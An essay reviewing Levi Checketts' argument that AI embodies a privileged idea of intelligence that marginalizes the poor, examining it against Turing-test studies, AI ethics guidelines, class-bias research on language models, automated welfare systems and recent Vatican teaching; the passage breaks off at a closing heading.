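# Levi Checketts on artificial intelligence and the marginalization of the poor

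## What did Checketts write about AI and poor people, and for whom?

Levi Checketts is an American Catholic ethicist who teaches in Hong Kong and writes about new technologies. In April 2022 he published a 25-page article, "Artificial Intelligence and the Marginalization of the Poor," in the *Journal of Moral Theology*, and in 2024 he expanded it into a book, *Poor Technology*. He argues in the article that AI, as engineers currently design it, cannot express the intelligence of poor people. Worse, he thinks, it will push their experience further to the margins, because a society that treats AI as the model of a mind will think less of anyone whose mind works differently.

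Much of this rests on a claim about epistemology, the account of what knowledge is and how people come to have it. Checketts thinks AI researchers inherited theirs from the comfortable classes of the Enlightenment, and that it leaves out how having or lacking money shapes a person's thinking. He puts this more bluntly in the abstract, writing that programmers "tend to see intelligence as what they have". He also limits the inquiry there to poverty in the first world, and most of his examples are American.

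### From a poor household to Vatican research on AI

Checketts chose this subject partly for personal reasons. He writes that he "grew up in first-world poverty", with few resources, stunted opportunities and no economic security. He adds that he never experienced how race, gender, disability or addiction can make being poor harder, and mentions in a footnote that his family owned its houses for most of his childhood. In a later interview, AI and Faith's *The Story of Levi Checketts*, he recalls that the family never starved but had no money for doctors' visits, new clothes or fresh food. He grew up in a Latter-day Saint household and went to college on full financial aid, where he was shocked by how his classmates took spending money for granted. He converted to Catholicism while in college.

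Checketts went to college at Notre Dame, according to his profile at Hong Kong Baptist University, where he is now an assistant professor of religion and philosophy. He took a master's degree at Boston College and, in 2018, a doctorate at the Graduate Theological Union in California, with the dissertation *Homo gubernator: A Moral Anthropology for New Technologies*. He told AI and Faith that he had to set the topic of poverty aside in graduate school because he could not work out how to address it. He came back to it while teaching business ethics at two colleges, one with many lower-income students and one with richer ones. The contrast helped him see where the interests of the poor came into the question of AI.

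When the article came out, Checketts was also leading an Asian subgroup on AI for the Pontifical Council for Culture, a Vatican department. U.S. Catholic lists him as leader of the Asian AI Research Group for its successor, the Dicastery for Culture and Education. He set up that group after moving to Hong Kong, according to the Sunday Examiner's *Global scholars gather in Hong Kong to discuss ethics of AI* (2024). In October 2024, the dicastery and his university's Centre for Applied Ethics, where he is associate director, held a conference on the ethical and social problems that AI poses in Asia. *Ethical and Social Concerns of Artificial Intelligence in Asia*, a journal article about the conference, starts from economics, global politics and the region's national AI strategies.

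### The special issue and its readers

The 2022 article belongs to a special issue on AI edited by Matthew Gaudet, who teaches engineering ethics at Santa Clara University, and Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the university's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. They had begun work more than three years earlier. In the center's *Gaudet and Green Co-Edit Special AI Issue*, Green explains that the ethical problems of AI had become important and "almost no one in Catholic moral theology" was working on them. He thought a Jesuit university in the middle of Silicon Valley was the obvious place to start. Gaudet had a wider public in mind, the "ethical layperson" who has no doctorate in philosophy or theology.

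The Journal of Moral Theology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers a broad range of subjects. Andrea Vicini writes on facial recognition and on AI in courts and workplaces, Noreen Herzfeld on whether autonomous weapons can satisfy just war theory, John Slattery on racism and bias in technology, and Roberto Dell'Oro on whether a robot can be a person. An interview with Bishop Paul Tighe, then secretary of the Pontifical Council for Culture, covers the Vatican's interest in AI. In the contents list, the summary of Checketts' piece describes AI as resting on a model of intelligence "far removed from the poor". His is the only summary in the list that mentions poor people, though the articles on bias and on social control deal with related subjects.

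Checketts writes for a narrower audience than Gaudet, who addresses laypeople. Checketts writes that the position of the poor is a challenge to AI that "should be normative for Catholic thinkers", and closes by advising Christians to work with conscientious researchers, petition governments to regulate AI, describe it as calculating machinery instead of calling it intelligent, and cooperate with companies and non-profits on software that helps the poor. These are tasks for people with some education and access. Poor people appear in the article as people its readers ought to understand.

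### What he had written before

Five years earlier, Checketts had made part of the argument without discussing the poor. *New Technologies—Old Anthropologies?* (2017), published in the journal *Religions*, deals with transhumanists who hope to upload human minds to computers. Their hope depends on "patternism", the belief that a person is essentially a pattern of information that could run on a machine. Herzfeld reprinted the article in *Religion and the New Technologies* (2017), which she edited.

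In it Checketts compares three opponents of uploading: the Protestant theologian Brent Waters, the Catholic theologian Celia Deane-Drummond and the secular philosopher Francis Fukuyama. Their objections are incompatible. Waters describes Christians as pilgrims bound for a heavenly city and everyone else as aimless nomads, while Fukuyama wants to protect humanity's genetic inheritance. A supporter of uploading can therefore dismiss each objection as a difference of philosophical opinion. Checketts replies that patternism is also a philosophical opinion, which its supporters mistake for science.

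To show this, he draws on two writers he also uses in the 2022 article. He cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for the point that the idea of thinking as calculation goes back to the ancient Greeks. From the sociologist Bruno Latour he takes actor-network theory, the view that technologies succeed by winning the cooperation of many people, institutions and things. So by 2017 Checketts already suspected that computer science rests on an unexamined philosophy of mind. That argument doesn't address poverty, and the only question of AI ethics in it is whether uploading endangers what it means to be human.

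*Artificial Intelligence and Moral Theology* (Green, Gaudet and colleagues, 2022), a group discussion in the same special issue as the article, brings together eleven philosophers and theologians, including Checketts. They discuss creation, the belief that God made human beings in his image, the relation of body and mind, and moral agency, and they propose careful ways of using AI in schools, workplaces and society. Green thought the discussion perhaps the most important piece in the issue and recommended starting with it. Neither its abstract nor its keywords mention poverty; the nearest keyword is "power".

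An author note reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks also lists articles by Checketts in *Theology and Science* and in *Techné*, a philosophy of technology journal of which he is now co-editor in chief. But the 2022 article is the one that connects his work on technology with his own background.

### The preferential option for the poor

The preferential option for the poor connects them. It is the principle of Catholic social teaching that the needs and experience of the worst off come first in moral judgment. "Option" here means a commitment that believers are obliged to make. The idea owes much to liberation theology, a movement that began in Latin America and whose writers do theology from the experience of poor and oppressed people. Two of them, Jon Sobrino and Ignacio Ellacuría, even wrote that there is no salvation outside the poor. The principle remains current in the Church's thinking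 about AI. When presenting Pope Leo's encyclical on AI at the Vatican, Lushombo (2026) cited an essay on the option for the poor by Óscar Romero, the archbishop of San Salvador.

Many Catholics have understood the option as a call to arrange the economy so that the poor are better off. Checketts accepts this but thinks it falls short. He reads the liberation theologians as also wanting people to understand what it is like to live in poverty, because being poor affects a person's whole experience of the world. He complains that moral theologians too often treat the poor as objects of compassion and forget that they are moral agents. Applied to AI, the option raises the question of whether the technology will make some people richer and others poorer, but Checketts is more interested in whether it will help give the voiceless an "authentic voice".

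A class Checketts took in his last year of college shows why he thinks material help is not enough. It was on the Catholic Worker, the movement that Dorothy Day and Peter Maurin founded to live among the poor and serve them. He told AI and Faith that Day and Maurin thought it obvious that the working poor gained from unions, welfare programmes and legal protections. But his own family was poor and tended to oppose all of these. A reformer who knows only what poor people lack will campaign for welfare and be baffled when some of them vote against it. Checketts puzzled for years over why they do.

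Checketts argues in the article that poor Americans learned some of their beliefs from the better-off. He says Ronald Reagan's story of the "welfare queen" left many of them believing that government aid is for the lazy, and that they learn to regard freedom from taxes, which mainly benefits the rich, as the American way. That may well be right about some families, but it fits poorly with his demand near the end that Catholics adopt an option *of* the poor and value poor people's understanding above that of the bourgeoisie. If some of what poor people believe came from the bourgeoisie, somebody has to separate those beliefs from their own, and in the article a professor does this.

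Checketts told AI and Faith that education itself separates people from the way the poor often think, which is why, he said, even liberation theology is about the poor and does not speak from their perspective. As a remedy, he proposes in the article what he calls a "hermeneutic of poverty", which means interpreting the world from the experience of being poor. He admits that any general sketch of that experience is "nearly meaningless", since a disabled widow in El Salvador and a child working in a factory in Nepal are poor in very different ways.

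### What he says AI ethics has neglected

Checketts opens the article with the film *Blade Runner*, in which an artificial human tells the man hunting him that to live in fear is to be a slave. The complaint about AI ethics is one sentence in the same paragraph. Checketts writes that the story raises a question that until now "has been radically under-addressed" in AI ethics: "how can AI inform our understanding of the experience of poverty", and of our obligation to the poor and oppressed?

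He does not survey the field to support this claim, or name any work of AI ethics as an example of the neglect. He also does not criticise the lists of principles that set out general values for AI, such as fairness, transparency and privacy. His complaint against theology is better developed. He says that nearly all theology comes from people who are not poor, and that far more needs to come from people who have lived in poverty, not merely studied it.

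The first half of the complaint is quite narrow, since it concerns what AI can teach people about being poor. A study of whether a welfare algorithm wrongly cuts off claimants would not answer that, however useful it was. Checketts knows that work on such harms exists, and in the AI and Faith interview he names four scholars who have written about the damage that misplaced trust in automated decisions can do. The second half, about obligations to the poor, is much wider, and the same study would count as relevant to it. Someone checking the complaint will therefore find less relevant work if they test only the first half.

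Checketts's main thesis does not depend on either half of his complaint that AI ethicists have neglected the poor. If many ethicists took up poverty next year, the complaint would no longer apply, but Checketts would still object if engineers kept building machines around the same idea of intelligence. It could also turn out that the field has neglected poor people but that his account of how AI researchers understand the mind is mistaken. We can check the complaint by reading what AI ethicists have published, but to test the thesis we need evidence about what AI researchers mean by intelligence and whether their meaning is changing how everyone else judges the minds of the poor.

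## Why does he say AI is built on a privileged idea of intelligence?

Checketts argues that AI researchers treat thinking as calculation, but poor people learn to think under pressures that calculation leaves out. In his view, a machine designed to make ideal choices will therefore not think as they do, yet rich companies and governments are teaching everyone to call it intelligent. He concludes that because Western moral thought ties a person's worth to reason, people whose minds seem to work differently stand to lose respect.

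### Thinking as calculation

The idea of intelligence behind AI is much older than computers. In 1666 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined an "alphabet of human thoughts" that a machine could process as a mind does. Ada Lovelace, whom many regard as the first programmer, thought a machine could never match a human being because it creates nothing original. Checketts also discusses two works from 1950. In one, Alan Turing proposed that a computer can be said to think if it wins an imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a computer and a person and has to say which is which. In the other, Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), wrote that nervous systems and automatic machines are alike because both base decisions on earlier decisions. The most recent thinker is Ray Kurzweil, a leading theorist of general AI, who on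 Checketts' reading thinks pattern recognition is all that makes human minds special.

Checketts takes his criticisms of this tradition from several writers. Dreyfus argued that people take in a situation as a whole and act on rules of thumb, so a computer that follows formal procedures will fail however much information it holds. Noreen Herzfeld argued that the tradition's idea of intelligence was typical of wealthy, able-bodied, heterosexual white men. Sherry Turkle and Seymour Papert found that people who program intuitively do as well as those who follow strict procedures, and that only convention makes the procedural style seem proper. Checketts wants to add the viewpoint of the poor to those the tradition has neglected.

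Herzfeld's description doesn't fit everyone in the story. Turing was gay, and a British court convicted him for it in 1952. Checketts' own account of Dreyfus raises a more serious problem. He credits Dreyfus with encouraging researchers to stop coding knowledge by hand and pursue machine learning and neural networks. If that is right, the field abandoned much of the theory Checketts criticizes decades before he wrote.

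### What being poor does to thinking

Checketts builds his hermeneutic of poverty from social theory, liberation theology and his own experience, starting with taste. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu held that people learn what to like from the class they grow up in, and that taste consists largely of disgust at what other people like. Poorer people learn to enjoy processed food, films with expensive special effects and religion that promises good things to those who endure, and richer people define their own taste against these. Checketts' example is Nickelback, a rock band that has had many hits but that many people claim to hate. Even tastes that look working-class may come from richer people. Jeff Foxworthy, who became famous for jokes about being a "redneck", is the son of an IBM executive. Checketts thinks that buying instant meals and small luxuries, which may look irrational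 to an outsider, makes sense once one knows how the buyers live and how they learned to want these things.

Scarcity also shapes choices. Checketts says that people who don't know where their next meal is coming from, or who get by but have nothing to fall back on, act in "survival" mode and rarely get to make an ideal choice. Some steal, and others share what they have with neighbours in the same position.

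In discussing shame, Checketts draws on the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács, who contrasted class consciousness, in which workers understand their position, with false consciousness, in which they believe they have more freedom than they do. Checketts thinks poor Americans are often divided between the two. They are always aware of being poor, but many try to pass as middle class, see their own poverty as temporary and look down on others who have just as little.

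He finds all of this in Bong Joon Ho's film *Parasite*. The poor Kim family forge documents and push out other servants to get jobs with the rich Parks. They learn to dress for the part but can't get rid of the smell of their basement flat, and they admire the Parks while treating rival workers as vermin. The film illustrates his themes well, but the Kims are also very good at calculation. They work out what each of the Parks wants and plan several moves ahead.

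Checketts doesn't want readers to conclude that desperation makes people vicious. He cites research published in 2010 by Paul Piff and colleagues at Berkeley, which found that people of lower social class are more generous, charitable, trusting and helpful. He attributes this to empathy, and asks readers to remember it when they compare poor people with upper-class programmers.

In Piff's first study, people of lower social class gave more in a dictator game, in which one player decides alone how much of a sum to share with another. Stamos and colleagues (2020), in *Having less, giving more?*, ran two replications with large samples and analysis plans registered in advance, one of them a close copy of that study with students in California, and found no evidence that people of lower class gave more. FORRT's *Having less, giving more*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records their attempt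 as a failure and lists no others. *Social status and unethical behavior* reports two replications of Piff's related 2012 field studies in which higher-status people behaved no more selfishly than others, and notes that some economists and sociologists have found them behaving better.

SPSP's *Are Poor People Actually More Generous*, an article from a society of psychologists, finds no good evidence that wealthy people are more selfish. The first of these failures appeared two years before Checketts' article, and he should drop the claim. Little else in his account of poverty depends on it, since poor people deserve respect whether or not they are kinder than everyone else.

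### Would a calculator take out a payday loan?

Checketts expects engineers to program AI to choose whatever it calculates will turn out best. He writes that such a machine will never fall for a payday loan or a pyramid scheme, buy unhealthy food, or feel ashamed of its class. It will also never feel the solidarity that poor people can feel with one another.

In an invented example, a woman takes home $600 a week and needs her car to get to work. The car breaks down, the repair costs $400, and she has no savings. A payday lender offers her $400 for two weeks for a fee of $60, an annual interest rate of 390%. Anyone who looked only at the rate would tell her to refuse. But if she loses her job, finding another will take about four weeks and cost her $2,400 in wages. The repair and the fee together come to $460. If she can't repay on time and renews the loan three times, she pays the fee four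 times and the total rises to $640. Even then, borrowing costs less on average if her chance of losing the job without the car is above about 27%.

Given all these facts and an estimate of that chance as low as one in three, a calculator would select the loan. For a colleague with $2,000 in the bank, the same rule would select paying for the repair from savings, because a loan would waste $60. The two workers may well reason alike here but face different constraints. According to the library description of Checketts' *Poor Technology* (2024), which puts his claim strongly, poor people do not think as the upper classes do. The loan example doesn't support that, but it does show how foolish a sensible person can look to an observer, human or machine, who sees the choice without the situation.

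Some of his other examples are harder to explain this way. A man who refuses a benefit he is entitled to because he despises people who claim it is not responding only to a lack of money. An economist could include his pride in the calculation, but a calculation that can include any feeling no longer leaves poor people out, and it is then hard to say what is privileged about it. Scarcity might also change reasoning directly, through the anxiety, stress and fatigue that Checketts mentions, but the study he cites there is about predicting psychosis and provides little evidence of how a worried person weighs up a loan.

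Checketts partly anticipates the objection in a footnote. He accepts that an AI programmed by a poor person could in theory make such decisions, but says it would never do so "with the real anxiety that comes about in poverty" and would not develop a taste. This is probably true, but it shifts the argument from how poor people decide to how deciding feels. AI also lacks the calm of someone with $2,000 in the bank, so if feelings are the test, it is as remote from the rich as from the poor.

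### Machines that learned from human writing

In the same footnote, Checketts mentions that AI often learns from data, which has become much more important since 2022. He wrote that year that no AI had clearly passed the Turing test or the Winograd schema test, and that both tests rest on an idea of intelligence as mainly calculation and information processing.

A Winograd schema asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In Checketts's example, "Mary saw the puppy in the window and wanted it", readers know at once that Mary wants the puppy. His account of this test was already out of date. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), models had scored over 90% on the original schemas by the time researchers introduced a harder set, WinoGrande, in 2019. People score 94% on WinoGrande. The best model scored 79.1% at first, and OpenAI's GPT-4 later reached 87.5%. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) cites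 a 2023 paper titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

Machines took a little longer to pass the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Without those instructions, the rate was 36%, as UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports. In a later run, judges correctly identified GPT-5 in 41% of fifteen-minute games.

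Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that Turing never set a time limit. They ran 37 games without one, and only one participant mistook the machine for the person, but they used GPT-4-Turbo, a much older model. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also ran games without a time limit, in Finnish, with ChatGPT 5.2, and expected the model to fail. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided, which is no better than guessing. The model had instructions to match the length of the human's answers, which may have helped it, but Checketts' statement about the Turing test is now out of date.

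The way the models passed is a bigger problem for him, because a machine that wins by being casual and fallible doesn't look much like one set to make ideal choices. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and doubted that this was the "math and logic problem-solving intelligence" Turing had in mind. In Finland, some judges took colloquial language as a sign that they were talking to a human, and they were right in only 2 of 23 cases.

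"Calculation" still describes how a language model works. It does a huge amount of arithmetic to predict the next word, and Kurzweil's "pattern recognition" is quite a good name for that. But Checketts mainly objects that a calculating model of the mind leaves out things like desperation, taste and shame. People have written a great deal about all of these, and language models have trained on much of it, so a language model can make the borrower's case for the payday loan, whatever it does or doesn't feel.

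Checketts could restate his argument in terms of whose writing the models learn from. He already cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned that language models absorb dominant biases from online text. In the Finnish study, Segersven and Henttonen asked for a prompt that would make a language model pass as human, and the result described a university student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who goes online every day. Checketts might look for examples like this, but it is one prompt from one study, and a working adult may be poor, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

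Their method could also test his claim. Segersven and Henttonen use the imitation game to find out whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. They mention an earlier game among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. People who have lived in poverty could question a model about falling behind on the rent. If it repeatedly failed to pass as one of them, Checketts would have good evidence that AI cannot express how poor people think.

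### How a machine's intelligence could become the norm

Checketts rejects the objection that "intelligence" means one thing for machines and another for people, because engineers model machines on human thinking and measure them against it, for example by comparing them with radiologists. He sees the reasoning as circular, since researchers build what they take intelligence to be and then call the machine intelligent because it does what they built it to do.

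He returns to actor-network theory, which he had used in 2017, to explain how their meaning might spread. The makers of an invention have to draw other "actors", human or not, into the network it needs, and any of them can resist. Checketts mentions a French attempt to develop an electric car with Renault, which failed because of problems with several actors, including engineers, components and the public. Those who join want something in return. Governments, for example, want facial recognition for policing. Once a technology is in place, it also changes what people expect of one another, as Latour showed even a seat-belt alarm does.

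AI has unusually powerful backers. Checketts lists Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, the American military research agency DARPA, and famous people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He expects that if they all say AI is intelligent, the public will accept it and think badly of anyone who departs from that model of intelligence.

This is a prediction about public opinion, and he offers no surveys to support it. Actor-network theory can explain how such a change would happen, but it can't show whether it is happening. When machines reached the old standard, some researchers instead changed their minds about what it measured. Bergen says that since AI can now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, "the real issue isn't raw brainpower", and he thinks the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Segersven and Henttonen no longer treat it as a test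 of intelligence. Employers and officials may not do the same, and they have far more power over poor people's lives than cognitive scientists do.

### Reason and dignity

A narrow idea of intelligence does more harm because, as Checketts points out, almost every Western moral theory gives intelligence moral weight. For Thomas Aquinas, human beings are in God's image because they are intelligent and have free will. Kant, the utilitarians and Martha Nussbaum, who judges societies by what their members are able to do and be, also count reason as morally significant. If people come to understand reason as what a calculating machine does, those who seem to calculate badly will seem to matter less. Catholics then face a contradiction, because they also believe in an option for the poor. Checketts later told Living Lutheran that his book is "about human dignity".

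Checketts thinks Catholics could either loosen the tie between intelligence and dignity or keep it and widen what counts as intelligence. Loosening it would help theologians who want to extend moral concern to the natural world. Other reasons to consider it are that crows and octopuses are clever and that some people have developmental disabilities. But Catholics would then need another explanation for human dignity, which he regards as an open problem. He focuses on widening the definition, and writes that intelligence includes the drive to survive, the limits that material conditions set, and an awareness of the stories a society tells and of one's own place in them.

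Widening the idea of intelligence doesn't solve the problem of disability, which Checketts raises himself. Someone with a severe developmental disability may not meet the broader standard either, and would still have a weaker claim to dignity. A few lines later, though, he gives a different reason for valuing the poor. He writes that human beings share dignity because God made them in his image, and that this image is Christ, whom others despised and rejected. This is closer to loosening the tie between dignity and intelligence than to widening the idea of intelligence. It is also the safer argument for readers who share his faith, because it would hold even if poor people reasoned exactly as rich people do.

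## Does AI ethics overlook poor people?

Checketts understated what had already been done. By April 2022 a book, a United Nations report and a court ruling had dealt with the harm that automated decisions can do to people on benefits. His complaint that AI ethics overlooks the poor is more accurate about the field's lists of principles, most of which promise fairness only in general terms. It may also apply to the people who write those lists, although nobody seems to have recorded whether any of them has been poor. Checketts makes neither point himself; he complains only about what the field has studied.

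### Poverty in the principles lists

In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI guidelines, and many later studies build on their collection. They found justice or fairness in 68 of the documents, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. Solidarity is the closest of these to the option for the poor, and it was the rarest of the eleven values they counted. Where it appeared, it mostly concerned jobs and the need for a social safety net. Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022) report in *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives* that a more recent review of 200 guidelines found much the same values to be the most common, namely transparency, reliability, accountability, privacy and fairness.

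A guideline can promise fairness without mentioning money, so these counts can't show whether the lists ignore the poor. An earlier study by the same three researchers provides slightly more direct evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Roche, Lewis and Wall (2021) searched Jobin's 84 documents for particular words, replacing a few documents that were no longer available. Only five documents contained any of the phrases "global poverty", "Global South", "global justice" and "global gap", which were counted together, while 55 contained "equality" or a related word and 45 contained "gender". None of the 18 documents from private companies mentioned developing countries, Africa or the Global South.

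But Roche and colleagues didn't search for "poverty" on its own, or for "the poor" or "social class", so their search would have missed a guideline on low-income families in Ohio. They list poor rural and urban communities among the groups that AI may leave further behind, but they looked only for women and the Global South.

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a useful test because the Church helped to write it. The Pontifical Academy for Life signed it in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian ministry. The rights section of the summary in the Rome Call's *The call* asks for regulations that protect people, "particularly the weak and the underprivileged". The six principles that follow are transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Inclusion here means that AI systems must not discriminate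 against anyone, because all human beings have equal dignity.

A ban on discrimination can fail to protect poor people. Suppose a benefits office programs its computer to close any claim if the claimant doesn't answer a letter within ten days. The rule is the same for everyone, and the computer has no data on race or sex. But people who move often, share a mailbox or work night shifts will miss more letters, and many of them will be the ones who most need the money. Nobody will notice the problem without asking how the claimants live. The Rome Call's signatories clearly care about such people, but nothing in the summary indicates what protecting them would involve.

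UNESCO's member states were more specific in their *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in November 2021, five months before Checketts' article. They agreed that governments should be able to assess how AI affects poverty and make sure its spread doesn't widen the gap between rich and poor. They also called for attention to low- and middle-income countries, which they considered underrepresented in the debate, as Roche and colleagues note. So at least one major document treats poverty as a subject in its own right, though it addresses what governments owe the poor rather than what being poor is like.

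### Who writes the documents

Most people who write about AI ethics work in rich countries. Of the 84 documents Jobin and her colleagues reviewed, 21 came from the United States and 13 from the United Kingdom, together 40%. The review could only include documents in five European languages, which Roche and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate the dominance of English-speaking countries.

Their 2022 study used a much larger collection, 463 documents from a list that the Council of Europe maintains, including academic papers and national strategies as well as guidelines. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany produced 32% of the documents, and the European Union, the Council of Europe and the United Nations produced another 27%. The researchers searched for eleven groups of terms on sustainable development and the Global South. A third of the documents contained none of these terms,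 and 41% of that third were principles, guidelines and charters.

Roche and colleagues then counted how often the terms occurred in each remaining document, as a percentage of the distinct words in it. Only 43 documents scored above 2%. UNESCO produced more of these than any other body, and the United Kingdom produced none. All 43 date from 2016 or later, which may mean interest is growing.

Even these low figures may overstate the attention paid to the Global South. The search terms include "India", "Asia" and "Africa", so a national strategy that mentions India only as a competitor would count. But the researchers left out "digital divide" and "global inequality", which would have raised the totals.

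Neither study tests whether people who have been poor take part in the debate, which Checketts would most want to know because his subject is poverty within rich countries. An official who drafts an AI strategy in Nairobi probably has a degree and a salary, much like one in Berlin. More authors from Africa and Latin America would make the debate fairer between countries, but they could still all come from comfortable homes. To find out, someone would have to ask the members of these committees how they grew up.

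### Measuring prejudice against the poor

Researchers began to measure prejudice against the poor in language technology around the time Checketts wrote. In *Are AI systems biased against the poor?*, Curto, Jojoa Acosta and colleagues (2022) tested word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. A program works out the numbers from the words that tend to appear nearby, so words with similar uses get similar lists. Researchers can compare two words by treating their lists as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If "poor" is regularly closer to insulting words than "rich" is, the program has picked up an association from its training text.

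Curto and colleagues examined embeddings from Google, Twitter and Wikipedia text and found bias against the poor. They found more bias in the Twitter embeddings when the terms described behaviour. They describe their results as the first data of this kind. The journal published them online on 28 June 2022, about two months after Checketts' article came out, so if they are right, he had no such data to cite.

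Curto later worked with a different team to study what people write about the poor. *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "aporophobia", which the philosopher Adela Cortina coined for fear and contempt of poor people. The team labelled 1,816 English tweets from late 2022. In 29% the writer expressed such contempt directly, and in another 40% the writer reported or criticized it in others. The team chose topics where they expected hostility, so these figures don't describe Twitter as a whole. Smell was one of the topics with many hostile tweets, which fits Checketts' reading of *Parasite*.

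Curto and colleagues consulted charities and government bodies that specialize in poverty, and three of the researchers did the labelling. Checketts might object that experts still decide what counts as an insult to the poor. The team agrees with him that the subject has had too little attention, and writes that most earlier work on online prejudice dealt with racism and sexism.

Class often enters research on language models only as a way of studying race. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models to state the social class of people from different racial groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "lower-class" for 12% of Black people, 4% of white people and nobody else. This is some evidence of how the model stereotypes Black people, but little evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be poor.

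In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested language models directly for class bias. They wrote 40 questions that ask a model to choose between two people identified only by class. One asks who should get a job dealing with clients if the decision rests on first impressions of clothing, and another version asks who should be turned down. Each question was used with all six pairings of four classes, giving 240 prompts for each of 13 models. Two researchers judged every answer and counted a refusal to choose as unbiased.

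Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a biased answer to one question out of 240, and Mistral's small model gave biased answers to 81. Bias also varied by subject. Models showed it in 25% of answers about lifestyle and living standards, 14% about etiquette and taste, 2% about education and 0.3% about crime. This would probably not surprise Checketts, given what he takes from Bourdieu about taste. Developers who have trained a model not to call poor people criminals may not have considered prejudice about how poor people dress.

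The overall rates don't measure prejudice against the poor, however. Kumar and colleagues count a preference for any class as bias, so a model that always favoured working-class people would score badly. Comparisons between upper-class and upper-middle-class people produced the most bias, at 19%, and neither group is poor. The rate was 11% for upper class against working class and 7% for working class against middle class. The Claude models' refusal rate, above 80%, doesn't show what they would do in a real hiring system, where a manager may supply an address and a work history without mentioning class. The researchers report that references to jobs and neighbourhoods can bring out biased answers without triggering a refusal.

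### Welfare systems before 2022

Research on automated welfare decisions fits Checketts' complaint much less well. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks examined three systems that sort poor people. Indiana had handed much of its welfare administration to private contractors, who replaced local caseworkers with call centres and automated processing. Over three years the state denied a million applications, 54% more than in the three years before. Los Angeles used a survey and a ranking system to decide which homeless people should get housing first.

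The third system was a statistical model in Pittsburgh that scores families after someone reports possible child abuse or neglect. It relies heavily on records from public services, which include therapy or drug treatment that a family gets through the county but not treatment it pays a private clinic for. Poor parents can look riskier partly because the county has more information about them.

Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, took up the same subject in a 2019 report to the General Assembly, warning that governments were using digital systems to cut welfare budgets and to watch and punish claimants. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a program that combined official records to look for benefit fraud. The authorities had aimed it at poorer neighbourhoods, and Alston had sent the court an opinion against it.

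Checketts could answer that Indiana's system was ordinary office automation and hardly AI, but the county in Pittsburgh uses exactly the kind of predictive model that AI ethicists discuss. He is aware that people worry about such things. The library description of his book lists control, bias and safety among the usual concerns about AI, and says he adds dignity and personhood.

Eubanks' well-known book on automated decisions, published four years before Checketts' article, also meets part of his demand for attention to the experience of poverty. Eubanks interviewed people who had been subject to these decisions. A mother on welfare told her that caseworkers used her benefit card records to track what she bought, and advised her to pay attention because people like Eubanks would be next. Being poor had taught the mother something about surveillance that Eubanks, a well-educated researcher,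 had missed, and this is the kind of knowledge Checketts asks for.

Checketts's complaint would have been easier to defend if he had said only that class gets less attention than race and gender in AI ethics. Curto's team and Kumar and colleagues both made that point several years later. The narrower half of his complaint, about what AI can teach people about poverty, also largely stands.

### Catholic teaching since the article

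The Vatican has since published two long documents on AI. Its departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025. Checketts' work for the culture and education department doesn't mean he had any part in the text. The departments warn against equating human and artificial intelligence too closely, because people may then come to value one another for the work they can do. They insist that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or mental achievements.

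This is very close to Checketts' worry about dignity, but without the argument about class. The departments also describe human intelligence as growing out of the body, relationships and lived experience, so they both widen the idea of intelligence and loosen its tie to dignity. But they write about human beings in general, and mention poor people mainly as people the technology should include and who stand to lose when a few companies control it.

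Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) says more about who benefits from AI and who is harmed by it. According to USSC's *Pope Leo XIV releases encyclical on artificial intelligence*, Leo argues that algorithms, data and digital platforms should be treated as part of the common good and not simply as private property. In passages Lushombo quotes, Leo describes children and adolescents crushing rock for rare earth elements in dangerous conditions, and says that colonialism now "appropriates data" as well as dominating bodies. He also doubts theories that promise automatic prosperity for everyone, since workers and indigenous communities often suffer the most.

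Most of this is about distribution and labour, but Leo also asks his readers to adopt the perspective of victims. To do so, they have to learn how the world looks to a person in the mine. This is roughly what Checketts means by a hermeneutic of poverty, although Leo's readers would still be interpreting from outside the mine.

In the commentary, Lushombo goes further than the quoted passages, citing a Congolese miner who said "We work on our graves" and suggesting that the Church in the global South could use AI to give people a voice. Lushombo, rather than the pope, also introduces Romero's claim that "it is the poor who tell us what the world is", which is the closest any of these texts comes to Checketts' option of the poor.

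## How did the book change the argument, and how have others responded?

In *Poor Technology*, Checketts is more specific than in the article about who profits from AI, and less hopeful that anyone could build it for the poor. Most published responses to the book are friendly. The most critical reviewer objects that many poor people hold the values Checketts blames on the rich, a problem he had partly recognized in 2022.

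### What the article asks Christians to do

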